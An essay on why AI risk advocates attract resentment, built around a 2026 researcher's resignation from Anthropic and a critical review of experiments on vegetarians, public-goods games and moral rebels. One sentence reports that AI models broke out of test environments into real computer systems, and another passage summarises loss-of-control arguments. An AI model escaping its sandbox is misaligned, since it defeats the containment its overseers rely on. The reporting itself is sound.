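# Why people resent those who warn about AI risk, and what changes it

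## What the warnings say and what counts as resentment

AI risk advocates are people who publicly warn that artificial intelligence may cause severe harm and who ask for a change of course. They include researchers, executives and employees at AI companies, and campaigners outside the industry. Many people agree or argue with them, but some also mock or dislike them, including people who share their worry. Most of the psychological experiments relevant to this dislike are about vegetarians, climate advocates and players of laboratory games, so applying them to AI means assuming that the same psychology is at work.

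One warning in 2026 reached far more people than any before it. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was leaving the industry altogether. He complained that the safety work at both companies could not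 withstand the pressure to race, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone, but she pointed out that he had not called the safety work fake. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

### What the advocates claim and ask for

Much of the warning is about loss of control, in which developers build a system more capable than they are, it pursues something they did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the full argument in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, and that systems beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, because nobody yet knows how to give them the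 right ones. In their view, a system with wrong goals and superhuman abilities would be lethal. They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. A critic can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of these steps, and that disagreement needs no psychological explanation.

Catastrophic misuse is a separate worry, in which the system obeys a person who wants to cripple a power grid or make a pathogen. Coxon's thread touched both fears, since he expected systems that could "hack anything" and also systems that would acquire power of their own. Recent events had made the hacking easier to picture. Huamani (2026) recalled in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken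 out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

Advocates often attach a probability to their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years; in April 2024, as Bensinger and colleagues note, he put the existential threat above 50%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites those figures to show that Coxon's concern was not new. All of these numbers are personal judgements, with no past cases to check them against, and two informed people can differ by a factor of ten without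 either arguing in bad faith.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI with a public warning a year later, and Mrinank Sharma did the same at Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. Among the others was an open letter of July 2026 from employees across the leading AI companies (more than 1,100 signers according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,300 according to Nolan). Warnings also come from outside the companies, from campaign groups such as ControlAI and from writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book drew praise from people with very different politics, including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher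 Yoshua Bengio, according to an anniversary post of the same name (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

The requests vary more than the warnings do. The July signers wanted the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced development until Congress had set up a regulator, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Coxon hoped for pacing agreements between the American labs and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. In his last post, he also urged lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like and to consider calling for different conditions. Unlike a request to Congress, which leaves out most listeners' own conduct, this one concerned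 what his former colleagues themselves should do, and that matters a good deal for who might take offence.

### Four reactions that look alike

A person who responds badly to a thread like Coxon's may think the warning is false, distrust the writer, dislike him, or oppose the policy he wants. People confuse these reactions because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

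Some people simply don't believe the warnings. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous." In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and a reader who accepts the distinction can want careful engineering while rejecting the forecast of doom. These are views about machines, and evidence about machines ought to settle them. In practice, disbelief can be hard to separate from resentment. Hamiel's next remark was that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory," and an outsider cannot tell whether the scorn came from the disbelief or contributed to it.

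Distrust is doubt about the speaker's reliability, including at least his experience and his motives. The political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted Coxon's experience and was surprised that anyone could be so certain "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months, and he had worked at OpenAI before that. Others doubted his motives and called the thread a marketing ploy. Coxon had expected this and wrote in the thread that it was "not a marketing stunt." Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, suspected the people around him, describing what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. Such distrust need not be hostile, because a listener who cannot check a claim about superintelligence has little to go on except who is making it and what they stand to gain.

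People can still dislike someone who warns about AI risk after they stop doubting that person's motives. Gizmodo mocked Jacob Coxon in the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, but the article reports that he does not stand to profit if his statements raise Anthropic's value. One headline is weak evidence of what its writer felt, since editors also mock people to get clicks, but it does show that ridicule need not rest on an accusation of greed.

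Opposition to the policy is the easiest of the four to separate out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he published a plan that ruled out halting model training. Others complained that there was no clear remedy. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that doomsday posts of this sort leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next," a complaint someone could make while still wishing Coxon well.

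Only dislike of the speaker is properly called resentment. We can distinguish it from other reactions by asking what would make the reaction go away. A convincing technical argument should persuade someone who merely thinks the warning is false. Someone who distrusts the speaker should trust them more if they build a longer track record or give up a fortune. Someone who opposes a ban might accept a less burdensome policy, but someone who resents the speaker could continue to do so after all of these changes.

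A person can agree with a warning, believe it is sincere, and still resent whoever gives it, as an invented case illustrates. An engineer at an AI company privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She has told friends this, and she stays because she thinks worse people would take her place. A colleague resigns and publishes a thread. She agrees with every factual sentence in it, including the one about people who stay for her reason, and she has no doubt that he means it. But she finds him insufferable, because he has publicly made an example of her compromise and strangers are calling him brave. She would tell a pollster that AI could cause extinction, but her opinion of her former colleague would sound like a sceptic's.

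A reader can also think Coxon brave and completely wrong. Dislike is sometimes rational. Someone who believes that an advocate is frightening millions of people for no reason has a moral complaint against him, and whether that complaint is fair depends on the facts about AI. Critics' dislike of a speaker is therefore not evidence that the speaker is right.

### From hearing a warning to judging the speaker

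A warning about machines could plausibly produce ill feeling toward the person who gives it in four steps. Someone hears the warning, infers something about themselves and the speaker, feels something as a result, and then judges the speaker, the message or both.

Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway.'" A researcher who reads this may infer that he thinks she is keeping her head down. She may also infer that he is courageous, or that he considers himself better than the people he left behind. Whatever he actually thinks, she can only react to what she infers. She then feels guilt or anger, or perhaps relief that somebody has finally said it. If she decides he is self-righteous, some of her discomfort lifts without her having to find a flaw in his argument.

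A retired teacher who reads the same thread has no job at an AI company to defend, so he may infer almost nothing about himself from it. He can still infer, for instance, that Coxon wants attention. So if resentment comes mainly from feeling accused, engineers should show more of it than the public. If it comes mainly from suspicion of motives, there is no particular reason to expect that gap.

The order of the steps is an assumption, and sometimes it will be wrong. A person's existing dislike of activists may lead them to read contempt into a neutral sentence, in which case the judgement came before the inference. Other people will weigh the argument without considering what the speaker thinks of them. Experiments help because a researcher can change one step, hold the others constant and see whether the final judgement changes.

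### How to read the experiments

Suppose a psychologist recruits 200 adults. Half of them read a resignation post that ends by urging colleagues to quit too; the other half read the same post without that ending. Everyone then rates how likeable the writer is from 1 to 7. (The study is invented, and so are its numbers.)

A computer randomly assigns each reader to one version, so that the two groups are alike, apart from chance, in politics, age, temper and everything else that might affect the ratings. If the groups' ratings then differ by more than chance would explain, the ending caused the difference. Comparing people who jeered at Coxon on X with people who applauded him would not establish cause in this way, since the two groups probably differed in many ways before he posted anything.

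Say the average rating is 4.0 with the ending and 4.6 without it, and that individual ratings have a spread (a standard deviation) of 1.2 points within each group. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

d = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.2 = 0.5

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels can mislead, because the groups overlap heavily even with a medium effect. If you pick one person at random from each group, a medium effect means the one who read the milder post will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 56% for d = 0.2 and 71% for d = 0.8. Effect sizes are also estimates, and with 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error around 0.5 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Many disputes about whether an effect is "real" arise partly because the samples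 are too small to settle the question.

Preregistration means researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect the data. Without it, they can pick the result that worked, often without noticing that they are doing so. If the psychologist asks about ten unrelated traits and the ending affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance. If the paper reports only that trait, a chance result will look like a discovery.

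Replication means running the study again on new people. When the effect fails to reappear, the original may have been a fluke, or the effect may depend on some detail that changed, such as the country or the wording. The larger and better-planned study deserves more weight, whichever came first. Researchers also try to explain why an effect occurs, usually by asking participants whether they felt judged and checking whether the answers correlate with the ratings. That evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers didn't randomly assign who felt judged. For example, people who dislike the writer for another reason may report feeling judged afterwards.

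Backlash means that people view the advocate, the cause or the policy less favourably after a warning than before it. These views can move in different directions. Readers might think less of a campaigner but more of the law he wants, and researchers who ask only about likeability would miss this. Ratings also take little effort to give and don't measure behaviour. Someone who rates a campaigner 3 out of 7 may still sign his petition, or may never have considered signing it.

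Online behaviour is also hard to interpret for other reasons. Coxon's first post had about 790,000 likes and 169 million views, a rate of less than half of one percent, and the views include people who came to laugh. Lichtenberg also warns, drawing on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", that a claim can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep running into it. This can happen to both true and false claims, so the size of an audience is little evidence of whether its members believed the speaker, and no evidence of whether they liked him.

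Even a large, preregistered and replicated experiment supports conclusions only about situations like the one it set up. A meat eater who hears from a vegetarian has usually chosen to eat meat that same day, whereas most people who hear from an AI risk advocate have never trained a model and never will. An engineer at an AI company is closer to the meat eater, but her salary and career are also at stake, and the vegetarian studies alone don't establish whether that makes the reaction stronger.

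## How expecting to be judged turns into dislike

Suppose two people at a work lunch turn down the beef. One says he has never liked the taste. The other says she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. Neither has commented on what anyone else is eating, but her moral reason, if it is sound, applies to everyone in the same position, unlike his taste. Diners who take her at her word can therefore infer, or believe they can, that she thinks they are wrong to eat the beef.

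Do-gooder derogation means putting people down because they act, or claim to act, on moral grounds. One prominent explanation is that people expect a morally motivated person to look down on their conduct, whether or not that person does. Minson and Monin (2012) set out this explanation in *Do-Gooder Derogation* and tested it on meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians. They call the expectation anticipated moral reproach.

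The verdict hurts because people guard their moral self-image closely. Most of us rate ourselves above average on good qualities, and Minson and Monin cite earlier work in which people did this more for morality than for competence. A colleague who thinks you are cruel is harder to live with than one who thinks you are bad at chess. A diner who feels accused could give up meat, which is hard, or argue with the principle, and might lose. The easiest option is to decide that the vegetarian is preachy and a bit odd, so that her opinion of his character no longer counts for much. Earlier research on social comparison had found people putting down those who outdid them, and even enjoying their misfortunes.

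The explanation can apply even if the vegetarian is wrong or insincere. It would also fit a lab researcher who eases her discomfort at Jacob Coxon's resignation by deciding that he is self-righteous, but that is an extrapolation, since all of Minson and Monin's participants were judging vegetarians. The cases also differ because Coxon openly challenged his former colleagues, while the vegetarians in these studies never spoke and the participants imagined their reproach.

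### What meat-eaters think vegetarians think

Minson and Monin first gave a one-page survey to 52 undergraduates in an introductory psychology class, and excluded the five vegetarians from the analysis. The other 47 rated their own morality and that of most vegetarians and most non-vegetarians, from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), with 0 as average. They also guessed how vegetarians would answer.

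| Whose morality | Meat-eaters' own rating | Rating they expected from vegetarians |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarians | 0.53 | 2.02 |
| Non-vegetarians | 0.21 | −0.87 |
| The participant | 1.60 | −0.47 |

The meat-eaters rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 of a point. They expected vegetarians to rate the gap about nine times as wide, at 2.89 points. They also thought a vegetarian who saw what they normally ate would rate them as less moral than average, two points below their own rating of themselves.

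Each student then wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and five judges scored how positive or negative each word was. Almost half the students (47%) gave at least one negative word. Nearly all of these students criticised vegetarians' character ("preachy", "self-righteous", "uptight"), and only a few said vegetarians looked pale or malnourished. The most common single answer was "healthy".

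The more moral superiority students expected from vegetarians, the more negative the students' words were. The correlation was −0.52, so differences in expected superiority were associated with about a quarter of the variation in how negative the words were. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 47 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.27.

Part of that correlation probably arises because "judgmental" and "arrogant" are insults but also describe someone who looks down on you, so a student who expects vegetarians to look down on him will naturally write them. Cause could also run the other way, with people who already dislike vegetarians assuming the worst about what vegetarians think. One participant commented that vegetarians could eat what they liked and "no one cares", so long as they left other people alone. It is hard to tell from this whether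 he felt accused or annoyed first.

The students were also asked for words about vegetarians just after imagining how a vegetarian would judge them. If imagining that judgment makes people harsher, the 47% figure is higher than it would have been without the prompt. And because the students never described meat-eaters, we can't tell whether 47% is unusually high.

Nezlek, Forestell and Krishnamurti (2023) filled that gap in *Spontaneous verbal descriptions of vegans, non-vegan vegetarians, and omnivores* by asking 672 American students for four words each about vegans, vegetarians and omnivores, with no questions about moral judgement beforehand. Negative words made up 22% of the descriptions of vegans, 7% of those of vegetarians and 5% of those of omnivores. Vegetarians also drew more positive words than omnivores, 31% against 23%. In Minson and Monin's published list, 36 of the 130 words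 about vegetarians are negative, or 28%. That 28% isn't strictly comparable with the 7%, because the 2012 judges scored even "cow" and "hungry" as negative, and because the students Nezlek and colleagues surveyed in 2020 could direct their hostility at vegans instead. But in the larger sample, vegetarians come off only slightly worse than meat-eaters, and most of the dislike falls on vegans, who depart further from what everyone else does.

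Nezlek and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation than fear of judgement, namely that people think better of those who resemble them. The more a student restricted meat, the fewer negative words they used for vegans and vegetarians, and the more they used for omnivores. A vegetarian has little reason to fear a meat-eater's moral judgement, so something else must explain her harsh words about omnivores. Dislike of people unlike oneself would explain them, and it could also explain some of omnivores' harshness towards vegans and vegetarians.

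### Imagining the verdict first

In their second study, Minson and Monin varied the expectation of reproach to test whether it causes dislike. They gave 255 meat-eating undergraduates a two-page questionnaire and randomly assigned the order of its parts. One group first rated their own morality and that of other meat-eaters, guessed how vegetarians would rate both, and then rated vegetarians on ten traits, such as kind or mean and humble or conceited. The other group rated the traits first. Neither group received information about what vegetarians really think.

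Minson and Monin averaged nine of the traits (they left out "religious", since it wasn't clear which end was the compliment) so that a higher number meant a harsher view. Students who had imagined the verdict first averaged 3.79 on the 7-point scale, with a spread of 0.55. The others averaged 3.62, with a spread of 0.48. The combined spread is about 0.52, which gives an effect size of

d = (3.79 − 3.62) / 0.52 ≈ 0.33

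This effect of 0.33 is between small and medium, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.58, so the true effect could be trivial or moderate. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had imagined the verdict first would give the harsher rating about 59% of the time. Imagining the verdict made these students a little less warm towards vegetarians, but both groups' average ratings were on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 4. Minson and Monin describe the reaction as ambivalence.

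They argue that any shift is striking when only four questions produced it. That is fair, but a small effect from such a mild prompt is a poor guide to the effect of a real accusation. An engineer who reads that she is gambling with people's lives might react much more strongly than the students did, or she might have heard it so often that she hardly reacts.

The list of traits also included "judgmental" and "conceited", and the paper gives only the overall average. A student who has just written that vegetarians would call him immoral has nearly called them judgmental already, so the average might have changed even if he found them just as kind and intelligent as before. The study also lacked a third group that first guessed what vegetarians think of something harmless, such as meat-eaters' cooking. Without that group, we can't rule out that any reminder of the difference between "them"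 and "us" would have had the same effect.

The causal claim rests on this experiment, which seems not to have been directly replicated. Much of the later work has added correlational evidence instead. *Moral rebels and dietary deviants*, a preregistered study, predicted that meat-eaters would see vegetarians and vegans as more moral but less sociable. Meat-eaters did find them less attractive as company, partly because they saw them as moralistic, according to Dolan (2021) in *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans*. This fits the idea that people dislike feeling judged, but it does not show that feeling judged comes before the dislike.

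### How much of the reproach is real

In Minson and Monin's study of 67 people from the same student population, 24 of them vegetarian, meat-eaters overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. They expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians gave them −0.33. That difference is large (d is about 0.9), although with so few people d could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.5.

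So the vegetarians did disapprove somewhat, but the meat-eaters greatly overestimated how much. The vegetarians may have understated their disapproval out of politeness, since it is awkward to call most of your fellow students immoral, even on a questionnaire. Other evidence also suggests that meat-eaters have some reason to expect disapproval. Vegetarians in *Underlying Differences Between Chinese Omnivores and Vegetarians* viewed omnivores more negatively than any other dietary group, and Nezlek and colleagues wrote of "mutual hostility" after seeing harsh words from both sides.

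A researcher could run the same check on AI by asking lab employees how moral they think Coxon considers them, and then asking Coxon. If employees overestimate his contempt as the meat-eaters did, he will lose goodwill over an opinion he doesn't hold. But some AI risk advocates openly say that working at a frontier lab is wrong, and employees who expect disapproval from them are right.

People who hold the minority view can also expect to be disliked for it. Many people privately favour eating less meat but go on eating it, and Bolderdijk and Cornelissen suggest this is partly because vegetarians and vegans keep quiet for fear of stigma. An engineer with private doubts about her employer might keep quiet for the same reason. Her colleagues would then hear about the risks mostly from people who don't mind being disliked, which could make the worry look more eccentric than it is. Bolderdijk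 and Cornelissen studied diet, however, and people at an AI company may keep quiet for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs.

### Disliking the messenger and hearing the message

At the end of Minson and Monin's second study, both groups answered questions about eating meat, such as whether they were comfortable with it and whether killing animals for food was cruel. The students who had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them, and then rated vegetarians more harshly, defended eating meat slightly less than the other group did, averaging 4.92 compared with 5.15.

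Minson and Monin had not expected this and offered an explanation afterwards. Both groups felt threatened, but at different points. Students who imagined the verdict first could relieve their discomfort straight away by rating vegetarians lower. Students who rated vegetarians first no longer had that option when they felt threatened, so they defended meat instead. On this account, people who disparage the bearer of an unwelcome message have less need to resist the message. Within each group, though, the students who rated vegetarians most harshly were also the most favourable to meat.

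The evidence for this is thin, though it would matter a good deal for AI if true, because people could sneer at Coxon and still move towards what he asked for. The difference between the groups missed the usual 5% threshold. It passed only after adjusting for how harshly each student had rated vegetarians, and because the experiment itself had changed those ratings, that adjustment can produce a difference that isn't there. Minson and Monin then asked 37 new students about meat without mentioning judgement. The average was 4.85, which they took as a sign that the students who had marked vegetarians down were back to normal. But with only 37 people, the margin of error runs from about 4.4 to 5.3, which includes both of the averages they wanted to tell apart.

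Another possible explanation is that the discomfort wore off with time. One group answered the questions about meat immediately after imagining how they would be judged, while the other completed ten trait ratings in between.

If easing the threat does make people more open to the message, then kinder ways of easing it should work too. One is self-affirmation, in which people reflect on a value or quality they are proud of. *The ‘me’ in meat* tested whether self-affirmation makes eating animals seem more wrong. One of its experiments failed to replicate the effect, and the pooled results of all its experiments gave only weak evidence for it. Minson and Monin's own result is best treated as tentative, which is how they described it when they asked for more research.

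### When generous players get punished

Economists and psychologists have found something similar in games played for money, where nobody gives a moral reason for anything. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one such game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by holding back. If all four put in everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. A player who keeps his 20 while the other three put in everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

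After each round the players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Players punished freeloaders, as most researchers had assumed they would. But in every city some players also punished people who had contributed as much as they did, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens. Where players did more of it, groups cooperated less. On average, players contributed 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

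Herrmann and colleagues list fear of moral judgement as one of several possible explanations, and they think revenge is more likely in most places. Players never learned who had punished them, but big contributors were the most obvious people to suspect, and players who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish big contributors in the next round. Punishment also helps anyone who wants to come out ahead, because spending one token to make a rival lose three improves your position relative to theirs by two.

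Parks and Stone (2010) came across the same hostility by accident in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*. They were studying how groups treat members who take too much, and found that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and took little. Follow-up studies ruled out the explanation that the generous member merely seemed confused or unpredictable. Some participants thought such a person set an undesirable standard. Others saw the person as a rule breaker, an objection more to standing out than to being good. In the experiment Kraft describes in *Generosity Can Breed Contempt*, 310 volunteers likewise shunned both the stingiest and the most generous members of their group.

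The main alternative to Minson and Monin's account is that people compete for status. In *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of this research, Raihani and Power (2021) point out that a good reputation is relative, so one person's generosity lowers everyone else's standing. Someone who can't or doesn't want to match that generosity can try to stop it or spoil it.

Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested this directly in *Why Hate the Good Guy*. Participants played a game of the same kind, and some knew they would then compete to be chosen as a partner in a second game that depended on trust. A comparison group had no second game. Players punished generous members more when they were competing, and neither confusion nor differences in how much people gave could explain this. They did so even when it reduced the benefits for the whole group, according to the University of Guelph's *People Love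 to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018). The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* estimates that, across studies of this kind, only about a fifth of all punishment falls on the most cooperative members, while most of the rest goes to people who don't cooperate.

### Fear of judgement or competition for status

These explanations are easy to confuse. Raihani and Power quote a player who voted to expel the most generous member of a group, complaining that beside this person "I look like a bad guy", and adding that he didn't believe he was one. He was worried about how he looked to others, and he was also defending his opinion of himself. Raihani and Power also report that outsiders who can punish but take no part in the game rarely punish generous players. They count this as evidence for social comparison, but it fits fear of judgement equally well. An outsider has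 no reputation to lose in the game, but he also hasn't made a selfish choice, so a generous player's conduct implies nothing about him. Experiments on moral rebels, people who refuse on principle to do what others in their position did, are ambiguous in the same way. Participants dislike the rebels, while onlookers admire them.

Neither explanation fits both experiments well. Minson and Monin's students were filling in a questionnaire about vegetarians in general. They weren't competing with a vegetarian to be chosen by anyone, so it is hard to see what status they stood to gain. In Pleasant and Barclay's game, the conditions differed only in competition. The generous players did nothing more reproachful when there was more competition, but hostility still rose. It seems likely that both motives exist and that the setting determines which matters more.

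*Why don't politicians talk about meat* cites research in which people found vegans more threatening when they gave up meat for animals or the environment than when they did it for their health. Fear of judgement would explain this, because a health reason implies no criticism of other people. But jealousy could also explain it, because people admire a moral reason more than a health reason.

A cleaner test would change whether people expect to be judged without making the person who warns them less admirable. AI engineers could read a colleague's resignation post, with half of them seeing an extra sentence that says people who stay are making a reasonable choice. That sentence makes him no less courageous, and strangers might admire him more for it. If the engineers who see it like him better than the others do, fear of judgement was probably part of the trouble. If they resent him as much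 or more, competition for status looks more likely. Because politeness alone would win him some goodwill, the researcher would also need to show both versions to people outside the industry and check whether the extra sentence raises the engineers' ratings more than theirs. A second test could keep the post the same and tell half the engineers that a journalist will compare them with its author. Competition for status would give those engineers a reason to like him less, while fear of judgement would give them little.

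The two explanations also imply resentment from different groups inside an AI company. Coxon's resignation implies a judgment of everyone who could have left and didn't, whatever they think about the risks. It threatens the reputation of a smaller group, the employees who are respected for taking the danger seriously. If competition for status is the stronger motive, safety researchers who stayed should react more coldly than engineers who never claimed to be worried.

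## Why people who took part react worse than onlookers

Frank Serpico, a New York police officer in the 1960s and early 1970s, took evidence of his colleagues' corruption to the New York Times. Outsiders admired him for it, but many of his colleagues did not. Reinhart (2017) recounts in *Resenting moral rebels* that Serpico was shot and that other officers may have set him up. One explanation for the different reactions is self-involvement, which means that people have already faced the same choice as the person they are judging, so that person's choice reflects on their own.

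Serpico's colleagues also risked losing their jobs, and perhaps going to prison, so we can't tell from his case whether wounded self-regard turned them against him. According to Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), research on how people react to principled objectors at work is conflicting. One line of work suggests that an objection can reaffirm shared values and please those who observe it. Resentment and approval could both be common if they come from different people.

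Monin (2007) pointed out that another person's good deed invites two comparisons. If a friend spends her evenings volunteering at a soup kitchen, you may learn something about what is right, as you would from hearing her opinion. You may also learn something about your own willpower, as you would learn about your fitness from running beside her. An onlooker can learn what is right from a principled refusal without it reflecting badly on him, but someone who has already gone along also learns that he could have refused and didn't.

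### The speech and the line-up

Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) ran four experiments on this for their paper *The rejection of moral rebels*. The figures given here for those experiments come from Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, which reviews all four in *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*.

In the first experiment, some participants voluntarily agreed to make a speech against their own opinion. They then rated another participant, who had either made such a speech or refused on principle. A second group, who had made no speech, rated the same two people. After dropping ten participants who had become suspicious, Monin and colleagues had 60 left, or about 15 for each combination of judge and target.

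The second experiment was a detective game. Participants read about a burglary and looked at photographs and descriptions of three suspects. Two were white, and the third, Steven Jones, was a black man with a criminal record and no alibi. The experimenters had written the descriptions to point to Jones, and most participants accused him. They then saw a form that another player had supposedly filled in. That player had either accused Jones too or refused to choose, calling the task biased and offensive. Onlookers rated the same player before they had tried the game. Of the 56 people who took part, the analysis included 49, about 12 per group.

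The third experiment repeated the game with only men, who were told that the other player was a white man. After exclusions, 117 participants remained.

| Experiment | Who judged | Obedient peer | Rebel | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | People who had complied | 0.59 | −0.50 | 1.19 for the obedient peer | .02 |
| Speech | Onlookers | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.72 for the rebel | .03 |
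| Detective game | People who had complied | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.71 for the obedient peer | .10 |
| Detective game | Onlookers | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.53 for the rebel | .21 |
| Detective game, men only | People who had complied | 1.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 for the obedient peer | .02 |
| Detective game, men only | Onlookers | – | – | 0.27 for the rebel | .33 |

Higher scores mean more liking, and scores can be negative. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide if people liked both peers equally, and a value below .05 is usually considered significant. Replication Index prints the speech-makers' rating of the rebel as 0.50, but that number must have lost a minus sign. A rating of 0.50 would make the gap 0.09, which is too small to produce the reported effect size, while a rating of −0.50 comes close to producing it.

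People who took part and onlookers differed significantly in their preferences in all three experiments, and this comparison is the test of whether self-involvement matters. The evidence for each group's preference taken separately is weaker. In the first detective game, neither group's preference was significant by itself, and in the men-only version the onlookers had almost no preference.

"Rejection" is also a strong word for some of these scores, since the men who had accused Jones still rated the rebel above zero. People who had complied also disagreed about him much more than about the obedient peer. In the men-only game, their ratings of the rebel had a spread of 2.27 points, compared with 1.15 for the obedient peer. The other two experiments show the same pattern, but onlookers' ratings don't. Probably some of those who had complied disliked the rebel a good deal, while others thought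 he was right.

The detective results have a more charitable explanation. The evidence in the game did point to Jones. A participant who had weighed it and picked him in good faith might think the rebel was grandstanding, and might reasonably resent being all but accused of racism when he believed he didn't deserve it. An onlooker who hadn't yet played would have less reason to see the rebel that way. This explanation fits the speech experiment less well, because the speech-makers had argued against their own opinion and presumably agreed with the rebel's.

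In the third experiment, Monin and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the other player would feel about them. People who had accused Jones expected the rebel to dislike them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their lower opinion of him. Minson and Monin later studied this anticipated reproach in meat-eaters. But participants answered these questions after rating the rebel, so their dislike of him may have come before the expectation.

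### Writing about something to be proud of

If a rebel threatens participants' good opinion of themselves, strengthening that opinion beforehand should make the rebel easier to like. Monin and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment. Everyone played the detective game first. Before seeing the other player's form, one group spent eight minutes on a self-affirmation exercise, writing about a recent experience in which they had shown a quality or value that mattered to them. The others wrote down what they had eaten lately.

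Among the people who wrote about food, those who saw the rebel's form liked him much less than others liked the obedient peer (d = 0.96). People who had affirmed themselves liked the rebel much more than the food-writers did (d = 1.30), which more than closed the gap. The study had 79 participants, with roughly 20 to 30 in each group, though the reported group sizes and test statistics don't quite agree.

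These are very large effects for a short essay that had nothing to do with race or policing, and other researchers have not reproduced them. The Reproducibility Project, which set out to repeat 100 published psychology studies, tried to repeat this fourth experiment. Taylor Holubar ran the replication online with paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. After exclusions it had 75 participants, of whom 20 judged the obedient peer, 28 judged the rebel after writing about food and 27 judged the rebel after affirming themselves. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly overall (p = .147), and the project recorded the replication as a failure. Across the project, only 36% of the 97 results that had originally been significant were significant again.

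The food-writers still liked the obedient peer better than the rebel, by 0.98 to 0.27 (p = .097). The effect size was just under 0.5, about half the original, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.0. Holubar had calculated that 18 people per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the original. But if the true effect were 0.6, as in the men-only game, a comparison of 20 people with 28 would reach significance only about half the time, so the nonsignificant result is weak evidence that people who comply don't mind rebels.

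The replication is more damaging to self-affirmation. Groups of 27 and 28 would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 1.30, so either the original figure was far too high or the online version of the exercise didn't work. Monin blamed the online version, objecting that Holubar had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question and that nobody had consulted him about the design, even though both of them were at Stanford. The data partly support him. Bressan (2019) reports in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* that the typical affirmation essay was 112 words long in the original and 29 in the replication. The original participants had also judged a fellow student of their own age, whereas the typical online participant was 15 years older or younger than the person they judged. People may find a refusal by someone so different less relevant to their own choice, which would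 weaken the basic effect as well.

Bressan has a stake in the argument, since the project also failed to replicate one of her own studies. She accepts that nobody has shown these flaws caused the result. A short essay may be too weak to affirm anyone, but only one small experiment supports the long one.

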